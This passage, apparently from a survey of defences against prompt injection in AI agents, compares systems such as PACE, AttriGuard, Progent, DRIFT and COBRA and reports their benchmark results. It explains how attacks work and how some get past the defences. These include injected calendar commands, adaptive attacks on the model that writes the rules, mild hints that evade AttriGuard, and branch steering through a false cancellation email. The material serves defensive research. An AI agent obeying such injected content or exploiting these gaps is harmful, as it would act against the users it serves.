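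The guarantee assumes that labels and policies are correct and that tools don't remove labels without the software detecting it. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, one tool is allowed to send private messages and another returns sent messages as public data, so an agent could send a private message to its own user and read it back as public.

#### The AgentDojo test

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 629 security cases. They did not simulate a user, so the software skipped every call that needed user approval. RTBAS stopped all attacks that violated the policies. In one workspace case, the injection was in text labelled as the user's own, which RTBAS does not track.

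The paper's headline utility loss under attack is under 2%. The loss was less than 1% with the judge as the screener and 3% with the attention scores. Without an attack, the losses were larger, at 10% and 7.4% respectively. The loss under attack probably looks smaller because attacks also make the undefended agent fail more often.

Results differed widely between suites. In the travel and workspace suites, RTBAS completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent. In the Slack suite, it completed only 22% of tasks with the judge and 33% with the attention scores, because many of those tasks require the agent to read a web page and act on it. In the banking suite, the judge roughly doubled the agent's token use and running time, which rose from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds per task.

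#### The privacy test

A second test had no attacker. Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks for a payment app, a flight-booking service and an online shop, with private data such as card and passport numbers in the agent's history. They decided by hand which tool calls disclosed private data and so needed the user's confirmation.

| Approach | Needless confirmations | Missed confirmations | Tasks completed without any approval |
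|---|---|---|---|
| Redact all private data | 0% | 51.4% | 35% |
| Confirm every call | 29.7% | 0% | 0% |
| RTBAS, judge | 8.1% | 10.8% | 40% |
| RTBAS, attention scores | 16.2% | 10.8% | 43% |

Because the software has redacted the private data, a missed confirmation here doesn't cause a leak, but the agent might try to book a flight without the card number and fail.

The test also measured how often the label on a call named exactly the right kinds of private data. The judge was right 70.0% of the time and the attention scores 57.3%. Assuming that every call discloses everything gives 56.7%, so the attention scores barely improved on that assumption on this measure. The test had only 37 tasks, so small differences mean little.

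### Where each argument came from

RTBAS gives the same label to the decision to make a call and to all of the call's arguments. But in the schedule email, the address comes from the user's request and only the body comes from the calendar. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, explains that a legitimate tool can become unsafe when one of its arguments comes from an untrusted source, and that a permission for the tool as a whole does not catch this.

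PACT, a guard presented in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), assigns each argument a role and a minimum level of trust. For example, it might require a trusted source for an email's recipient but not for its body. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records sources in a graph that links each earlier call to every argument it supplied. If it can't find a value's source, it treats the value as attacker-controlled. It also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row a value has passed through, and treats two or more as a sign of a disguised injection.

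In CaMeL, these links are easy to record because the program passes values by name. In the ordinary loop, the model writes each argument as new text, so the guard has to infer its source, for example by finding the same address in an earlier tool result. Even correctly identifying the source doesn't establish why the agent made the call. For example, an injection could make the agent send John Doe a false message at the address the user supplied.

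### PACE: provenance and permissions

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a tool call's arguments and also checks whether the user's request permits the call. It uses the authenticated request, a description of each tool's effects, and a record of the agent's earlier calls and results.

1. The software freezes the proposed call so that its arguments can no longer change.
2. It compares each argument with values from earlier results. A match links the argument to its source in a graph. The software also looks for protected values, such as passwords, in a fixed set of encodings.
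3. The path check searches the graph for routes from untrusted or protected data to a harmful effect. It proposes the cheapest way to cut them, which usually means blocking the call.
4. The permission check lists the call's effects and compares them with permissions derived from the user's request alone. These cover the operation, the target and the budget, among other things.
5. The software allows, changes or blocks the call and adds the outcome to the record.

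For the schedule request, the permission would cover an email to John Doe. The path check might still flag the email for blocking, because its body contains untrusted calendar entries. The two checks would then give conflicting results for a call that the user asked for.

Li and colleagues describe two versions of PACE that resolve the conflict differently. PACE-C, the certified version, runs a call only if it passes both checks. PACE-P, the version they tested, can restore a call that fails the path check if it passes the permission check. PACE-P therefore loses the general guarantee that untrusted data has no recorded route to a harmful effect. It can still rule out irreversible or outward effects beyond the user's permissions, except through repairs that the developer declared in advance. This narrower protection assumes that the software derives the permissions correctly, that the tool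 descriptions list all relevant effects, and that every call passes through PACE.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows the reason for the compromise. They switched the parts of PACE on and off in 1,167 cases with Qwen-3.8-27B. The AgentDojo cases gave these results.

| Parts switched on | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check | 0% | 13.6% |
| Permission check | 0% | 64.6% |
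| All of PACE-P | 0% | 67.2% |

The path check stopped the attacks by blocking most of the agent's work. Li and colleagues attribute most of PACE's security to the permission check. On every benchmark they tested, at least one configuration other than the full combination reached the lowest attack success rate.

The reported results on the full AgentDojo benchmark are for the most successful group of attacks on each model. PACE-P reduced the success rate from 48.0% to 0% on Qwen, from 99.8% to 5.1% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 100% to 8.1% on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. It did much worse on InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, where 30.8% of the enhanced attacks on gpt-5.6-luna still succeeded.

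PACE-P reduced utility by at most three percentage points across the full benchmarks, but the loss can be larger with a different mix of tasks. In the 1,167-case experiment, utility on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive search on 30 AgentDojo cases, with up to 50 attempts per case. It succeeded in 21 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE-P. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE-P could still be as high as 11%. They chose only attacker goals that the user's request did not permit, which favours the permission check. The test therefore provides no evidence about attacks that stay within the permissions, such as sending John Doe a falsified schedule.

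The tracing can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces, and it does not cover effects that a tool's description leaves out.

### AttriGuard: running the step again

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, don't trace values at all. They test whether the agent would still make a call if the data it had read contained the same facts but no longer told it what to do. The quantity they would like to know is the control effect of the data on a call c:

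CE(c) = log p(c | H) − log p(c | H₀)

Here H is the agent's actual history, and H₀ is the same history with the steering removed from the tool results. If the agent would make the call with 90% probability in both cases, the effect is zero. If removing the steering lowers the probability from 90% to 1%, the effect is about 4.5 using natural logarithms, and an injection is the likely cause.

Commercial models often don't expose these probabilities, and nobody can construct a perfect H₀. AttriGuard therefore approximates the comparison by running the step a second time.

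1. The agent proposes a tool call from the original history.
2. Another model rewrites the tool results. It turns code-like structures into sentences, and requests addressed to the reader into reports about what the text says. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for an action.
3. The agent chooses its next call again, with its own past actions unchanged but the rewritten results in place of the originals. Keeping the past actions fixed stops the two runs from drifting apart for unrelated reasons.
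4. The software compares the calls. If the second run doesn't use the same tool, it blocks the call. If the tool and the arguments match, the call runs. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the user's task.
5. In place of a blocked call's result, the agent receives a warning and continues with the task.

In the schedule example, the email to John Doe should appear in both runs because the user asked for it. An email to an outsider should appear only in the first, because the second run uses data in which the injected command has been rewritten as a report. Using the rewritten data for the task itself would be simpler, but it loses details. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini with no attacks present, that design completed 61.8% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for AttriGuard.

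AttriGuard reduced the success rate of each of four fixed attacks to zero or nearly zero on all four models that He and colleagues tested, using 882 AgentDojo cases. Without a defence, the strongest attack succeeded in 33.0% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers excluded 62 cases, some because the user had told the agent to follow untrusted content and some because the attack only changed the text of an answer. The defence depended heavily on the amount of rewriting. When the software only flattened code-like structures, 12.2% of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded.

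In the same tests, CaMeL also had an attack success rate of 0%. Li and colleagues measured a rate of 36.1% against CaMeL on gpt-5.6-luna, so comparisons between defences depend heavily on how each group set up its tests.

For the adaptive test, He and colleagues used a version of the automated search by Nasr and colleagues and gave it a description of the defence and feedback on each attempt. Within 200 attempts per case, the search succeeded against AttriGuard in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini (6.6%) and 6 of 61 on Llama 3.3 70B (9.8%). Against MELON, it succeeded in 82.0% of the cases on Gemini. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further successes against AttriGuard.

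All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The search had replaced the command with a mild hint that the site had more information. Visiting the site was a plausible part of the user's task, so the agent did so in both runs. This weakness is hard to fix because there is no command left to remove. He et al. state that AttriGuard is not provably robust.

Legitimate calls can also fail to reappear. On Llama, AttriGuard lowered utility in the travel suite by roughly 20%. He et al. attribute the drop to long tasks of up to 18 tool calls, in which every call must pass the comparison. They suggest asking the user about a suspicious call instead of blocking it. AttriGuard also made the agent about three times slower.

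### NeuroTaint: influence that leaves no copied text

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which checks an agent's log for three kinds of influence after the run and does not block any calls. Its inputs are the tool calls and their results, the agent's written reasoning and memory operations, and a list of the tools that count as untrusted sources or sensitive destinations.

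- **Rewritten content.** A web page leads a research agent to include a confidential patient note in a memo, but in different words. NeuroTaint compares both the wording and the meaning of the source and the memo.
- **A changed decision.** A planted search result makes an agent send its findings to an outside server when it would normally have run some code. The call need not contain any text from the search result. NeuroTaint replaces the result with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have made the call.
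- **Delayed use.** An agent saves a confidential forecast to its memory and uses it in a report three days later. NeuroTaint stores the source along with the saved text, so it can connect the two sessions.

The software first builds a graph of where the data went. For each sensitive call, it then looks for content from an untrusted source. If it finds none, it runs the test for a changed decision.

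Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint's precision was 0.921, so about 8% of the flows it reported were not real. Its recall was 0.935, so it missed 6.5% of the real ones. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

The benchmark results don't show that NeuroTaint protects an agent better than FIDES, because Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the three kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for. FIDES reacts to any forbidden path from a source to a tool, whether or not harmful content travelled along it. That is sensible for prevention but produces false alarms in this test. A recall of 93.5% is useful for auditing, but a guard needs higher recall because an attacker can keep trying.

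### What a wrong estimate costs

The systems differ in what remains true when their estimate of influence is wrong.

| System | Missed influence | False influence | What holds anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues' method | The new output may lack something | The output keeps too strict a label | The new output's label is correct if the documents' labels are |
| RTBAS | The model works without data it needs | The user gets a needless request for approval | No call breaks the policy without approval, given correct labels and policies and tools that preserve labels |
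| PACE-P | A permitted call may carry private or false data | The path check objects, but the permission check can overrule it | No irreversible or outward effect goes beyond the user's permissions except through declared repairs, provided that the permissions and tool descriptions are correct and PACE checks every call |
| AttriGuard | The attacker's call runs | The software blocks a legitimate call | No guarantee |
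| NeuroTaint | The audit omits a harmful flow | Someone has to review a harmless flow | No guarantee, and no calls blocked |

The first two systems have the strongest guarantees about influence because the model never sees the data they leave out. PACE-P's guarantee comes from its permissions and would hold even if its tracing failed.

Even a perfect estimate of which data influenced a tool call would not be enough to decide whether to block it. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn the file's identifier only from a search result, and the same result may contain a request to send a copy to an outsider. Both emails depend on untrusted data, but the user authorised only the one to Alice.

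The paper's own guard, SARA, checks separately what influenced a call and whether the call is permitted. One model identifies which actions the tool results suggest, without deciding whether they are malicious. Before a call with outside effects runs, SARA checks it against the user's goal and the results of earlier authorised calls. An address that first appeared in a suspicious instruction does not become acceptable just because it appears again later. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.63% of cases in the four main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. SARA still relies on a model to interpret the untrusted text, and its designers count any harmful call it approves as a failure of the defence.

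## Privilege rules on tool calls

In the tests of PACE, most of the protection came from the permission check, which ignores where data came from. Some guards use only this kind of check. They compare the name of each tool call, and usually its arguments, with a list of what the user's task needs, and block everything else. Security engineers call this least privilege. Developers don't have to label any data, and the planning model can read tool results directly, but the protection depends on how accurately the list reflects what the task needs.

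### Tool filters

The simplest list contains only tool names. AgentDojo's early defence, which later papers call a tool filter, uses such a list to disable every tool the task doesn't need. In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on GPT-4o-mini and found that attack success fell from 30.7% to 7.6%, with little change in utility. The agent also used about 40% fewer tokens than without a defence, because the model no longer had to read dozens of tool descriptions.

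A low attack success rate may partly reflect the model's own resistance to injections. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the attacker already controls the agent and checks whether the list allows any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. Lists written by four recent models ruled out 83% to 87% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the researchers designed attacks around tools that the user's task requires, and a list ruled out only 32% of them.

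A filter has to allow or withhold a tool for the whole task. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The model that chose the tools withheld the email tool because the user had not asked to send anything, so the task failed when the to-do list called for a reply.

### The form of a Progent rule

Progent, a guard by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), adds conditions on the arguments. Each rule either allows or forbids calls to one tool when certain conditions hold. A condition can compare numbers, look up a value in a list or match text against a pattern. A rule also has a fallback, which is what happens in place of a blocked call. The software can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. In simplified notation, a policy for the schedule request might look like this:

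```
allow  read_calendar when day == "today"
allow  send_email    when to == "john.doe@company.com"
forbid send_email    when attachments.length > 0
       fallback: return "Send the schedule without attachments."
```

Before each call, ordinary software applies the policy without consulting a model.

1. It selects the rules for the tool that the agent wants to call.
2. It checks the forbid rules. If the conditions of one hold, the software blocks the call and uses that rule's fallback.
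3. It checks the allow rules. If the conditions of one hold, the call runs.
4. If no rule applies, the software blocks the call.

The rules allow the agent to read the calendar and to email John Doe without attachments. If an injection in a calendar entry makes the agent try to email an outsider, the software blocks the email because no allow rule matches. The default error message gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so the agent can still send John Doe the schedule.

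Progent's rules do not depend on who may read each calendar entry, so a meeting without John Doe does not block the email, as it can with reader sets. But the rules do not restrict the body of the email, so an injection can still falsify the schedule. Progent also checks each call separately, as Tiffany and colleagues point out, so this policy does not stop a hijacked agent from sending John Doe fifty emails.

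### How a model writes and revises the rules

An organisation can write fixed rules that apply to every task and that no task-specific rule can override. Writing the task-specific rules by hand would be impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent has read any untrusted data.

Some requests don't contain enough information to write a complete set of rules. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent emails and posting a summary to the user's own Slack account, so Progent updates the policy during the task.

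1. After a tool call, a model decides whether the rules may need changing. It sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the result.
2. If they may, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that tests logical formulas, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one blocked.
4. If there is no such call, the update is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval.

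If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Changing the permitted recipients from "John Doe or Ana" to "John Doe" is a narrowing, while changing them to "anyone at company.com" is an expansion. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one also counts as an expansion. Developers can have Progent approve all expansions, refuse them all, decide according to the tool, or ask a person.

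Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, so an injection can't add a permission without approval. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. But an update that narrows the policy can still leave the wrong permission in place. Suppose the user asks the agent to email the schedule to whoever is running the nine o'clock meeting. The organiser is unknown, so the first policy allows email to any address. An injection in the calendar might then lead the model to restrict the rule to the attacker's address. The solver would accept this update because the old policy already allowed email to that address.

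### Progent's own results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the rules. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and utility stayed about the same. On Agent Security Bench, another injection benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of tools the task needed. Hand-written rules stopped these attacks too.

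In the AgentDojo test, the researchers allowed common read-only tools in every task and approved all expansions automatically, to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore did not contribute to the 1.0% attack success rate, which reflects how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the rules. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed unchanged throughout the task. Revising the rules lowered it even though nobody reviewed the expansions, presumably because the narrowings blocked more attacks than the expansions let in. The rate was zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Expansions made up only 6% of updates.

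Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on the update step. One injected a request for the rule writer to permit the tools the attack needed, and another used an automated search. Narisetty and colleagues put the attacks' success rates at roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

### DRIFT: a plan that can change

DRIFT gives a simpler job to the model that revises the rules. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a planner model writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that would complete the task. For each call, it also writes a checklist of the required arguments and any earlier results they depend on. For the schedule request, the sequence would be a calendar read followed by an email. The email's checklist would fix John Doe's address as the recipient and require the body to come from the calendar. The sequence constrains control, meaning which tools run and in what order, and the checklists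 constrain data.

A validator compares each proposed call with this plan. If the agent departs from the planned sequence, a model classifies the new tool as reading data, changing data or interacting with a third party. DRIFT approves reads automatically. For the other two types, a model checks the planned and actual sequences of calls against the user's request to determine whether the agent is still working on that task. If it is, DRIFT adds the call to the plan; otherwise, the user has to approve it.

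Approving every read is convenient, but it is risky if the model classifies fetching a web page as a read, because the page's address can leak private data.

The third part, the isolator, handles injections that do not change any tool call, such as one that makes the agent recommend a particular hotel. A model reads each tool result and lists any instructions that conflict with the user's request. Ordinary software then removes them before the result enters the agent's memory.

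Li and colleagues measured the effect of each part on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Parts switched on | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Isolator only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

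The fixed plan stopped most attacks, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. In a separate comparison, fixed plans did about as well as flexible ones on tasks of one or two calls, but their success rate dropped sharply on tasks of three or more. The validator recovered most of the lost utility but more than doubled the attack success rate. The isolator brought that rate back down.

DRIFT's best result therefore depends on a model that detects malicious text, a kind of defence that adaptive attacks have repeatedly beaten. Li and colleagues tested the isolator against two such attacks, one written by hand and one found by automated search, and attack success rose only to about 2%. However, they optimised the automated attack on a small sample of cases, so their test was weaker than the one that broke the earlier filters.

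With GPT-4o, DRIFT and Progent had similar attack success rates, 1.7% and 2.2% respectively. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT's rate was 1.4%, but Progent's rose to 9.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model can sort tools into three types and answer a yes/no question about the user's intent, but struggles to write a whole policy. Both systems do much worse on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks.

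### The LaunchSafe test of Progent

The main independent test of Progent is by Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe Research, who repeated and extended Progent's adaptive evaluation in June 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace suites with all of that suite's attacker goals. They ran the experiment three times with Progent's default settings, which let the model widen the rules.

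The standard attack was the AgentDojo attack that most studies use. The adaptive attack targeted the rule writer. It presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step of the user's task, to try to get the model to add the necessary permission. The table gives averages over the three runs.

| Defence and attack | Measure | Banking | Slack | Workspace | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
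| No defence, standard attack | Attack success | 19.0% | 58.3% | 0% | 25.8% |
| | Utility under attack | 31.9% | 47.5% | 56.3% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | Attack success | 1.9% | 10.8% | 0% | 4.2% |
| | Utility under attack | 31.9% | 20.8% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | Attack success | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.6% |
| | Utility under attack | 31.0% | 19.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

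Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often on average than the standard one. However, it did better than the standard attack in banking and worse in Slack. The percentages correspond to 8 successes in 216 banking runs, up from 4 with the standard attack, and 5 in 120 Slack runs, down from 13. Narisetty and colleagues think the adaptive attack's harmless wording probably made the agent less likely to follow the injection, which would have outweighed any effect on the rule writer. The adaptive attack's low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

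The zeros for the workspace suite are not evidence for or against Progent. In a typical run that the researchers examined, the injection reached the model, which ignored it and answered the user's question about appointments. The agent could complete three of the suite's six attacker goals when asked directly, so lack of ability explains only part of the result. In banking and Slack, the users' tasks already involve payments or messages, and the model was more easily led to make another payment or send another message.

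Utility under attack fell by two fifths, whereas Progent's own tests, which used GPT-4o to write the rules, showed little loss of utility. A 7-billion-parameter model probably writes worse rules than GPT-4o, which would fit DRIFT's comparison of GPT-4o with its smaller version. The agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the rules and reviewed them after tool calls.

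The test has other limits. The three runs gave similar results, but they all used the same 24 user tasks. Narisetty and colleagues left out the travel suite because the small model got stuck in very long loops. They tried only one adaptive template, and they did not optimise attacks against the model's internals or design any to use only tools that the rules permit. The study has not been peer reviewed, and LaunchSafe builds security tools of the same general type. The researchers acknowledge all these points and call the result a preliminary data point.

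### The model that writes the rules

The weakest part of this approach is the model that writes the rules, especially once it reads untrusted data. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious tool results may lead Progent's update step to relax the restrictions. Shi and colleagues reply that the final decision remains deterministic. Even if an injection manipulates the model, the solver detects any expansion of permissions, and ordinary software checks every call against the approved policy.

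This reply holds only if the approver judges each expansion correctly. If Progent approves every expansion automatically, the solver detects the attacker's new permission, but the system still grants it. If Progent refuses every expansion, the permission never takes effect, but the agent can't finish Alice's to-do list. If a person decides, security depends on that person's attention. A deterministic check also enforces the initial policy even if that policy is bad.

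Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, avoid the update problem with Conseca, in which a model writes the rules once, using only trusted information. This includes the user's request and can include details that the developer considers safe, such as the addresses of known colleagues. Each rule comes with a plain-language reason so that a person can review it. For a request to answer urgent work emails, one rule allowed messages only from the user to addresses at work.com, with "urgent" in the subject. As printed, however, the rule's pattern does not require the address to end at work.com, so it would also accept one at work.com.example.net, which a reviewer who read only the reason would miss.

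In a small test, an agent completed an average of 12 of 20 tasks with Conseca and 14 without any rules. When the researchers planted an email asking for security reports to be forwarded, Conseca blocked the forwarding except where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian call such requests a fundamental limit, because the rule writer can't predict which tasks the emails will contain.

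Sapien, published by Tiffany and colleagues in October 2026, also keeps runtime data away from the rule writer in most cases, but its rules can refer to what the agent finds later. A rule for paying an invoice can require the agent to read the invoices and then pay exactly the amount listed for the named supplier. An attacker who alters an invoice can change the amount paid but not the rule. For the schedule request, a policy could allow one calendar read followed by one email to John Doe, which would rule out the fifty emails that Progent's rules permit.

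When the user delegates the task to a document, such as a to-do list on a web page, Sapien writes further rules from that document. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has in effect made the page part of the request. For their security test, they make the stricter assumption that an attacker who can write to the page gains every permission. In this test, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of the AgentDojo attacks and 65% of those on Toolathlon, twice as many as a list of tool names did. It completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an undefended agent, but writing the rules took 43 to 100 seconds per task. Most of the remaining attacks differed from legitimate behaviour only in what the agent wrote, such as the body of a permitted email.

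Developers can also write the rules before the agent is in use. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes CSAgent, for which developers write separate rules for the different intentions a user may have when calling the same function. This prevents an attacker from influencing the rule writer, but the developers have to foresee those intentions.

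FORGE, by Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), uses rules written in Datalog, a logic language for databases. A rule might deny any payment without prior approval, and a denial always overrides a permission. FORGE can also account for earlier events that may have influenced a call. With one such policy, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, while utility without an attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

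A model can translate a company's written rules into Datalog for FORGE. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the translation isn't guaranteed to be correct, because the model may omit or invent a clause, so someone must check it before use. With translated rules for airline customer service, agents completed 81.5% of tasks, up from 74.7%. The test had no attacker, so the improvement came from catching the agents' own mistakes, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's rules.

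## What the guarantees cover and how untrusted data can still steer a plan

Some of the defences described so far come with guarantees that hold whatever the attacker writes, but these guarantees rule out different things. For example, an agent that keeps strictly to its plan can still delete a meeting because a stranger claimed in an email that it was cancelled.

### Three properties

Control-flow integrity means untrusted data can't add an action to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues define a plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order for any results they may return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always follows a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

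Explicit secrecy means that the agent doesn't copy protected data, or anything calculated from it, such as a sum, to a forbidden place. A tester can check a run by recording the agent's steps and repeating them exactly with different protected data. An outsider must see the same output both times. Because the steps stay fixed, the test misses any influence the data had on which steps the agent took.

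Noninterference means that the protected data has no influence at all. Here the agent runs twice from the start, with inputs that differ only in the protected data, and it may take different steps each time. The observer must still be unable to tell the runs apart. If x ~ y means that x and y look the same to the observer, a program P satisfies noninterference when

x ~ y ⇒ P(x) ~ P(y)

The same definition works for integrity. The two inputs then differ only in untrusted data, and every output labelled trusted must stay the same.

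CaMeL provides control-flow integrity, and its policies add checks on the data that tools receive, but there is no proof that these checks catch every forbidden flow. Garby and colleagues note that the CaMeL paper describes a formal treatment as a "crucial direction" for further work. FIDES provides explicit secrecy, with a proof that covers only its own agent loop.

The design patterns come without proofs, but the definitions indicate roughly which guarantees they provide. Plan-then-execute and code-then-execute provide control-flow integrity if ordinary software enforces the plan. So does the dual LLM pattern, as long as the privileged model receives only variable names. None of these three patterns limits where data may go, so they don't provide explicit secrecy. The action-selector provides more than control-flow integrity against indirect injection, because tool results never reach the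 model and can't influence its choice of action. Map-reduce allows some influence, since an action may depend on a yes or no that a model extracted from an untrusted file.

### Branch steering

Suppose a user asks an agent to check whether a client has cancelled today's meeting. If so, the agent should delete the meeting, and otherwise it should send John Doe the schedule. A CaMeL-style planner might write this program:

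```
mail = latest_email(about="client meeting")
off  = ask_quarantined("Is the meeting cancelled?", mail, type=yes_no)
if off:
    delete_event("client meeting")
else:
    send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=read_calendar("today"))
```

Anyone who can email the user can now choose the branch. If a stranger writes that the meeting is cancelled, the quarantined model correctly answers yes and the agent deletes the meeting. The email contains no instruction for a filter to detect. The agent takes only steps from the plan and copies no secret, so it satisfies both control-flow integrity and explicit secrecy. It violates only noninterference, because a different email would have led to a different action.

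Researchers use the term branch steering for attacks in which untrusted data determines which branch of a plan runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count this as a violation of control-flow integrity, since the attacker can only choose among branches the plan already contains. Choosing among n branches gives the attacker at most log₂ n bits of control, but that is a poor measure of harm, because a single bit can be enough to delete a meeting or release a payment.

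Full noninterference would make this task impossible, because the user wants the email's content to determine what happens. A developer can instead have the agent ask the user before it deletes anything, as CaMeL does when untrusted data determines a change. The developer could also have the program accept only emails whose authenticated sender is the client, or limit what the agent can do in each branch.

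### COBRA: limits on each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applies the third option to agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Branch steering is a bigger problem for these agents because the planner can't predict what a web page will look like, so it has to write a branch for every situation it can foresee. The paper's system, COBRA, works in five steps.

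1. A planner model writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. If the program needs a security-critical value that no permitted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it.
2. Ordinary software lists the program's branches and actions. The planner then sets limits for each branch, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values a request may contain. It has not yet seen any web content from the task.
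3. During the task, a quarantined vision model reads the screen and reports values in a fixed format, such as a price. Ordinary code uses them to choose the branch.
4. Another component combines the limits of the current branch with those of the branches around it. Limits from a branch that the agent has left expire.
5. Two proxies, programs that sit between the agent and the network, check outgoing traffic against the limits. One handles web requests and the other handles calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

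COBRA checks network traffic because the same mouse click might open a harmless tab or confirm a bank transfer.

Zingrillo and colleagues aim for data-flow integrity, which they define to mean that untrusted data influences neither the choice of branch nor the security-critical values in an action. COBRA enforces a weaker property, because an attacker's text can still select a branch or supply a value that satisfies the limits. For the client meeting, COBRA could ensure that the agent deletes only that meeting, but a false cancellation could still trigger the deletion unless the planner had required a trusted source for the answer.

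#### Results

The designers built a benchmark for this attack, STEER-Bench, with 101 tasks and 199 attack cases. On the cases that ordinary agents could attempt, 94.4% of attacks succeeded against a standard agent loop and 89.5% against a dual LLM agent without branch limits. None of the 199 succeeded against COBRA. When the designers switched off the protection that each case targeted, attacks succeeded in 87.6% of cases. COBRA kept 97% of the dual LLM agent's utility when there were no attacks, and it blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless cases.

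COBRA's attack success rate of zero on STEER-Bench is evidence that it enforces its limits, but not that the planner chose good ones. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action violates the limits in force at that moment, so a harmful action within those limits would not count.

The designers also used four benchmarks by other researchers, with 1,312 attacks in total. COBRA blocked all 1,259 that they considered within its scope.

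| Benchmark | Attacks | In scope, all blocked | Why the rest are out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 51 | 21 | They use channels that the proxies don't inspect, such as a mail protocol |
| WASP | 21 | 19 | The harm depends on the meaning of free text |
| MCPTox | 1,223 | 1,210 | A malicious server does something different in response to a normal call |
| MCPSecBench | 17 | 9 | Most exploit flaws in other software |

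Separating the planner from web content was enough to stop all 51 OS-Harm attacks, including the 30 out of scope. On WASP, the result depended on whether COBRA had a detailed description of each website. Without one, COBRA can restrict the agent to certain sites but not to certain operations on them, and all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. Few websites may want to publish these descriptions. The researchers' crawler produced descriptions that included every necessary operation for only about 70% of the tasks they checked.

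The fixed plan also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. On 361 computer tasks without attacks, COBRA completed 38.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 as both planner and screen reader, while an ordinary agent using the same model completed 51.0%. Both had up to five attempts per task. With GPT-5 as the planner and a small model reading the screen, COBRA completed 36.8%. The small model alone completed 23.5%, but at least some of the improvement comes from GPT-5.

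COBRA also can't check a value that never appears in a network request. If an online shop's checkout request contains only item numbers, the agent has to read the total price from the screen. An advertisement or customer review could display a false price that the vision model mistakes for the real one, and the order would still appear valid to the proxies.

### False data instead of instructions

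An attacker can supply false data, such as a fake price, and can also make it look as if it came from a trusted source. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this disguise systematically. The attacks in the paper exploit the structured records that tools return. An email record, for example, has a sender field, which the mail service fills in, and a body, which the attacker writes. Punctuation separates the fields.

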